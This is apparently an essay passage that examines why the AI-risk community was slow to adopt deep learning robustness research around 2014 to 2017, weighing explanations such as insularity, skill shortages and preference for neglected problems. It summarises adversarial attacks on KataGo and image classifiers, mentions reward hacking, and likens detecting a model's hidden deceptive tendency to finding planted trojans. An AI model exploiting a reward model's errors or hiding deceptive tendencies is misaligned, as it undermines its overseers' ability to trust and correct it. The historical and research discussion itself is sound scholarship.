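Many early writers on AI risk expected somebody to design advanced AI from a theory of reasoning. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, MIRI planned to build such a system itself, because it thought that aligning an AI made with ordinary machine learning was probably infeasible. A group with that plan has little reason to study how trained networks fail, since it does not intend to build one.

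MIRI's documents fit this account. Its 2013 post recommended methods that were already transparent, and most of its 2014 agenda concerned idealised agents. Many machine learning researchers also doubted neural networks. Rif Saurous, a graduate student in an MIT group from 1997 to 2002, told Ngo that the group had more or less explicitly dismissed them. Its members admired the results of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, but could not get their own networks to train when they tried to reproduce his work. They settled on methods with better theory behind them, and about ten years later faster chips and Hinton's team proved the group wrong.

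If expectations caused the delay, uptake should have followed evidence of what deep learning could do, and it roughly did. "Concrete Problems" came out in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But the paper grew out of essays from 2015, so AlphaGo cannot have started the change. Ngo also says the belief that deep learning would simply scale up came much later. He dates an unpublished document by Amodei arguing for it to around 2018. He recalls that in 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team human-level AI might be about six years away, and that almost nobody at the company except its co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic. Researchers could evidently start work on the faults of deep networks before most of their colleagues expected such networks to lead to advanced AI, and MIRI's second agenda required only the assumption that these networks might do so.

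Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside offered a variant in 2022, arguing that the community had put a very large share of its effort into reinforcement learning, which left few people for the rest of deep learning. A few of the first safety researchers had thought reinforcement learning the most promising route to advanced AI. Many other people came to the same view after AlphaGo, because an agent can learn from cheap simulations while a classifier needs people to label its examples. The variant fits the community's work in 2016 and 2017, which used examples such as a robot trained by rewards and programs playing Pong. It helps explain which networks the community studied but does little to explain why it started late.

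### Expecting robustness to arrive with capability

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the nonprofit FAR.AI, says the safety community often assumed that poor robustness would disappear as systems improved, in which case it didn't need a research plan. The assumption was plausible because a network that recognises objects as well as people do might also represent them much as people do, and then a change too small to mislead a person would not mislead the network. Some faults did fade, such as the worst errors of the commercial face-analysis services, and nobody in 2014 could have known which ones would.

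FAR.AI's main evidence against the assumption is its own experiment on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Its researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. It also beat two other strong Go programs, but it is a poor player in general. Daniel Filan, who interviews safety researchers for a podcast, reckoned that he could teach a beginner to beat it in a day or two. KataGo became harder to exploit when it searched further ahead before each move, but the attack still worked at 10 million steps of search, far more than KataGo needs to outplay people. The team had picked Go because it expected Go programs, whose whole purpose is to withstand an opponent, to be unusually hard to exploit.

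Image classifiers had become better at handling altered images, but their accuracy was still far below what they achieved on unaltered ones. One of the best methods with a mathematical guarantee ensured 77.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against very small changes, but only 54.6 per cent against changes three times larger, which were still invisible. AlexNet had reached about 62 per cent on unaltered photographs in 2012.

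FAR.AI subjectively estimates a 20 per cent chance that somebody solves robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45 per cent chance that this happens afterwards and a 35 per cent chance that it never happens. It accepts that better systems are often more robust. The Go program KataGo is known to be weak at positions that need careful counting, so it may have lost because of a gap in competence that a more intelligent system would not have. People who expect advanced AI to be decades away will find this argument more convincing than people who expect it soon.

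There is little evidence that the assumption explains the delay. The post that reports it doesn't say who held it or when. The 2016 plans are evidence against it, since Taylor and colleagues wrote that networks still had adversarial examples after adversarial training. Some members of the community may have held the assumption without writing it down. If so, it could help explain why the community left most robustness research to others after 2016, when it certainly knew of the problem.

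### Research that seemed off-target

Researchers might also have concluded that the work on tiny changes to photographs had nothing to do with real danger. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this case in detail in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty papers that used the same setup, in which an attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it only by a tiny amount, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. They could not find a real product or service whose attackers would face such limits.

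Attackers often have easier options than subtly altering an input. People who pirate sports broadcasts can crop the picture heavily, because their viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a message from scratch. Many papers gave the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it, but that takes expertise and may fail in changing light. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works in any light, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could use a clear spray that spoils the photograph, which would defeat human reviewers as well as software.

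Gilmer and colleagues also described an attacker who submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Many published defences, including Mądry's, make this attack easier because they reduce the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry's defence for handwritten digits had survived every attack within the standard rules, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked, usually within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network.

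Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of mistakes a classifier makes is the wrong measure for security, because it also matters how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other systems. For example, the fast gradient sign method examines only a tiny fraction of possible images, yet it finds a mistake almost every time. He also defended research on tiny changes to images as basic science. In his 2014 paper, he had meant them as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions had not carried over, according to the joint paper.

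This explanation fits the dates poorly. The criticism appeared in July 2018, two years after "Concrete Problems", and there is no sign that anyone in the AI risk community had made it in 2014. The explanation also doesn't fit how the community used the research. A robot that exploits errors in its own reward network need not keep its changes small, and neither must a machine that builds the object its classifier most confidently calls a screwdriver. Gilmer and colleagues themselves describe adversarial weakness as a case of Goodhart's law, which "Concrete Problems" had connected with reward hacking. If the limits on the attacker had put the community off, its plans would probably have relied on Nguyen's fooling images, which had no such limits. But "Concrete Problems" used the tiny changes in its argument about rewards and listed the fooling images under security.

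### Insularity

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who works on interpretability and adversarial attacks, made the most detailed charge that safety researchers were insular. He had recently co-written a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. One of its 21 topics covered the approach that safety researchers favoured, working out a network's mechanisms by hand, and they had produced a significant part of the work on only four. Casper had often heard people in AI safety advise newcomers to start projects rather than spend much time reading.

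Casper's main example is a change of terminology. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used "entanglement" for the way a network mixes several concepts across the same units, and a large literature on separating them followed. Chris Olah and co-authors described units that respond to unrelated things in 2017, and in 2020 called them "polysemantic". According to Casper, they mentioned the older literature only briefly and without a citation. In 2022 safety researchers proposed making the units in a layer compete so that each would represent fewer concepts. They said little about earlier methods of the same kind, although AlexNet had used a form of competition between units. Casper says the 2022 discussion of superposition covered related work far better. He also argues that finding a hidden deceptive tendency in a model is nearly the same technical problem as finding a "trojan", a fault that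 an attacker plants by tampering with the training data.

Readers disagreed about Casper's essay. One said that safety researchers had likewise neglected the literature on inverse reinforcement learning when they studied how to infer human values. Another said that the community's knowledge of causal reasoning had stopped at a textbook from 2008. But a third objected strongly, arguing that recasting old ideas is valuable in itself and that Casper had caricatured the case for it. A fourth thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for work that resembles an older field, and pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solved real ones. Casper answered that six years of work on small mechanisms had shown no clear trend towards useful tools.

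The AI risk community has itself recast existing ideas in a useful way. "Concrete Problems" grouped an evolved radio, a self-reinforcing advertising program and Goodhart's law under the name "reward hacking" and proposed a common cause, which let researchers study them as a single subject. New names do harm when they stop people from finding what others have already learned. Ngo's 2026 post *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* treats the gap between the two groups' concepts as important enough to need separate discussion. If he is right, some of what looks like renaming may be an attempt to ask a different question.

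Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that is still closed in some ways. Most of its nonprofits depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, and its researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London often share offices, homes and friends. Transformer's main funder is the donor that the article singles out as perhaps the most prominent, so the article does not flatter the magazine's own backer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, defends bypassing conferences because even the fastest take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. That defence works for researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years, but it would have been a poor reason for leaving a published paper unread in 2014.

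The safety community papers that Casper criticises all date from 2017 or later. For the years before uptake, the evidence of insularity is the lack of citations to the relevant deep learning papers in MIRI's 2014 agenda. But MIRI could also have read those papers and thought them irrelevant.

### The same fault in mainstream deep learning

Mainstream deep learning researchers also neglected work in neighbouring fields. Dalvi's team had described attacks on classifiers in 2004, nine years before Szegedy's team did, and Biggio and Roli complain that the deep learning papers mostly started from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues agree that research on defences developed without close ties to this earlier work. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley had earlier built a filter to withstand a real spammer tactic, misspelling the words that filters look for, whereas deep learning researchers borrowed an artificial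 attack scenario from one another.

Researchers outside AI safety rename ideas too. In 1989, Thorpe used the term "distributed coding" in his work on how a network can represent more concepts than it has units. Long after that, Bengio used the term "entanglement", and other researchers later used "bottlenecking" for a related technique.

By this standard, a 30-month uptake lag is unremarkable. The comparison is a little unfair to deep learning researchers, because the early security work concerned simple models and many specialists thought nonlinear models might be safe. The AI risk community had less excuse, since it studied how advanced machines might go wrong and the outside results concerned the strongest systems of the day. Still, such delays are common enough that this one does not need an explanation specific to the community.

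### Resistance from mainstream researchers

The researchers who insisted on short-term issues at the 2016 White House symposia held a common view. Conn mentions a well-known remark by Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered work on alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion.

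Amodei described the reception differently on Conn's podcast in August 2016, two months after "Concrete Problems" came out. He said the response from AI researchers had been extremely positive, and that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, had told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, because they could not see how anybody would work on the problem. "Concrete Problems" described problems that a researcher could write a paper about. Amodei was promoting his own work and quoting friendly coverage, but Etzioni's remark was public, and he had no reason to be polite.

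If Amodei is right, the community could have reduced the resistance earlier by being more specific, so its own writing was part of the cause. Resistance can keep outsiders from joining a field, but it doesn't stop the field's members from reading published papers. At most, it slowed uptake indirectly, by leaving members with fewer acquaintances who would have pointed the papers out. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, since the complaints at the symposia and the community's first real use of outside work came in the same summer.

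Besides the resistance between people worried about the near and the distant future, researchers concerned with present harms worked apart from those concerned with accidents, although their subjects overlapped. Amodei said on the podcast that his interest in safety grew after Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. A fairness researcher would call this discrimination. Amodei attributed it to distribution shift, saying that the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white people and should have detected that the input was unfamiliar. Yet his paper had set fairness aside as a different class of problem. He described a healthy debate among his colleagues over which social effects deserved most attention, and said he had met nobody who thought that only one of them mattered.

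It is hard to tell how deep the division went, because the conference counts in *Whose Safety?* put papers on ethics and on safety in separate categories and cannot show how often people from the two sides worked together. The division helps explain the lag on fairness, the only one that had not ended by February 2017. "Concrete Problems" acknowledged the fairness research but left it to others. The division has no bearing on adversarial examples.

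### Few people with machine learning skills

Amodei also said in 2016 that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky came from outside machine learning. MIRI's 2013 post treats deep learning and neural networks as two separate techniques, which suggests that there was a gap in knowledge of machine learning.

On this explanation, uptake should begin when trained people arrive, and it did. Amodei had built speech recognisers at Baidu and Google and had seen them fail on accents and background noise. He told the podcast that when he became interested in safety, he looked up the literature, as any researcher would. He found a fair amount, much of it old, scattered among groups that did not know of one another and often tied to one application. "Concrete Problems" was meant to collect this work and bring it up to date. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted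 problems he could test on existing systems. The connection was therefore made by a machine learning researcher who read the writers on risk, without those writers having to find the machine learning literature themselves.

A shortage of skills doesn't fully explain the slow uptake, because the community already had some of them. Steinhardt and Christiano both commented on MIRI's 2013 post and later co-wrote "Concrete Problems". Christiano spent part of 2013 on a paper about logic and probability that didn't involve neural networks. MIRI chose the research it wanted and worked with people suited to it, so the shortage was partly a result of the expectation that theory would matter most. Reading the research also took less skill than running experiments. Someone who had never trained a network could see that a photograph of a bus labelled "ostrich" was relevant to an argument about machines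 misunderstanding people. The shortage better explains the absence of experiments before 2017, when people such as Goodfellow and Papernot, who had attacked networks for years, helped OpenAI report the attacks on game-playing agents.

The shortage may have lasted. In a 2023 post that Transformer quotes, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in machine learning venues. One was "We don't know how to write ML papers." They also said that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to, that they were too busy, and that nobody wanted to publish there.

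### Fear of speeding up AI

People who think advanced AI may be catastrophic have a reason to avoid research that makes AI more powerful, and studying the faults of networks can have that effect. Zeiler and Fergus looked inside AlexNet and used what they saw to lower its error rate, and Goodfellow's adversarial training made a network more accurate on ordinary digits. A cautious group might have avoided both kinds of research for this reason.

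Reward learning gives the worry more support. Ngo argues that the community's work on learning from human ratings, which began with simulated robots and Atari games, eventually made language models commercially useful. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human ratings to those from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Christiano, who did much of the early work, has replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversation. Ngo finds this implausible. If Ngo is right, the worry was justified, but it did not keep the people with the most reason to worry from doing the work.

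Ngo also doubts that the fear guided MIRI during this period. In 2015 Nate Soares said its research was driven by asking what the researchers still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler. Ngo concludes that the aim of helping safety more than capability was a background consideration for MIRI, and became a main argument only as effective altruists, who justify work by its expected consequences, gained influence. He bases this on his reading of a few old posts. In the same essay he blames consequence-based reasoning for what happened later, so he has some interest in dating its influence late.

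Even a group that took the fear of speeding up AI research very seriously could have read Szegedy's paper and used it in an argument without doing so. MIRI later decided to withhold most of its own work, but a group that withholds its work can still read other people's papers. The fear can explain missing experiments and publications, but it hardly explains missing citations.

### Leaving funded problems to others

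Donors with limited money do most good, other things being equal, where few others are working. Suppose that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, $n$. One more researcher then adds

$$\ln(n+1) - \ln(n) \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

The thousandth person to work on a problem contributes about a hundredth as much as the tenth. By this reasoning, it was sensible for the small AI risk community to leave robustness to the National Science Foundation and the technology companies.

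Unlike most of the other explanations, the preference for neglected subjects has support in documents from the time. Soares and Fallenstein said in 2014 that they had kept to subjects few others were studying, and Open Philanthropy asked Steinhardt in 2015 about security research that attracted little investment. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* uses the same reasoning in 2023. It rates robustness as well studied but with only modest progress, and favors developing safety methods that still work when the networks in them can be fooled. Many such methods use a helper network to train or check the main one, as in learning from human ratings, and a main network rewarded by the helper has an incentive to exploit its mistakes. FAR.AI considered tolerance of these mistakes highly neglected.

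A preference for neglected problems does not explain the slow uptake well, because robustness was also neglected when MIRI wrote its agenda. Biggio and Roli counted 150 papers in the two years to the end of 2017, but in December 2014 there were only a few on deep networks. The preference would have favoured working on robustness in 2014 and leaving it to others by 2018. The community did something closer to the reverse, ignoring the subject while it was small and taking it up as it grew.

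The argument for leaving work to others also assumes that somebody reads the results. A group that declines to duplicate research on adversarial examples should be able to cite it, as "Concrete Problems" cited research on fairness. MIRI's 2014 agenda cited no research on adversarial examples. A popular field can also have neglected parts. Casper told Filan that the overlap between adversarial attacks and interpretability was very neglected, although each subject was popular. He argued that robust networks tend to be easier to interpret, that a good way to test an understanding of a network is to use it to mislead the network, and that a successful attack reveals something about how the network works.

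It is also uncertain how far funders followed the rule of favoring neglected work. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy's grants in 2017 included $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to groups connected with universities and $3.75 million to MIRI, the smallest and least fashionable of the three. An Open Philanthropy staff member justified MIRI's share partly by saying that its theoretical research had won little support among AI researchers. Ngo thinks the grants favored prestigious groups over neglected work. He now does the sort of theoretical research that MIRI did, and admits that he could be accused of arguing for his own field. Still, the sums fit poorly with the idea that the community's main funder avoided whatever the mainstream liked.

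### What the dates can separate

Some of the explanations have evidence from before 2017 and some have only what people said later:

| Explanation | Written evidence from before 2017 | Fit with the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected another kind of AI | MIRI's 2013 post and 2014 agenda | Good for 2014, partial for 2016 |
| Expected robustness to improve | None found | Poor, since the 2016 plans treat the problem as serious |
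| Research off-target | None found | Poor, since the criticism dates from 2018 |
| Insularity | Missing citations in the 2014 agenda | Possible, but others explain the same gap |
| Mainstream resistance | White House symposia, 2016 | Weak, since uptake happened the same summer |
| Few machine learning skills | MIRI's 2013 post, Amodei's 2016 account | Good, especially for experiments |
| Fear of speeding up AI | None found | Weak, since it does not prevent reading |
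| Preference for neglected problems | 2014 agenda, 2015 conversation | Stated at the time, but robustness was then neglected |

The two explanations that fit best are hard to distinguish. The expectation of another kind of AI and the shortage of machine learning skills would each explain both the silence in 2014 and its end when researchers like Amodei arrived. He had the skills because he had chosen to work on deep networks, and he chose them because their abilities impressed him. Insularity would explain much the same sequence, with a newcomer bringing in the outside literature.

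Open Philanthropy's August 2015 conversation with Steinhardt comes closest to testing these explanations. He worked on machine learning at Stanford, so he had the skills and contacts, and mainstream resistance had not kept him out of the field. The foundation was asking for neglected security problems, so the preference for such problems should have led him towards adversarial examples. The notes, which cover only the main points, don't mention them. He may have expected the weakness to fade or thought it irrelevant, but these explanations have the least evidence from the time. Another possibility is that few people yet thought of it as a security problem, since Szegedy's team had been studying what networks learn, without an attacker in mind.
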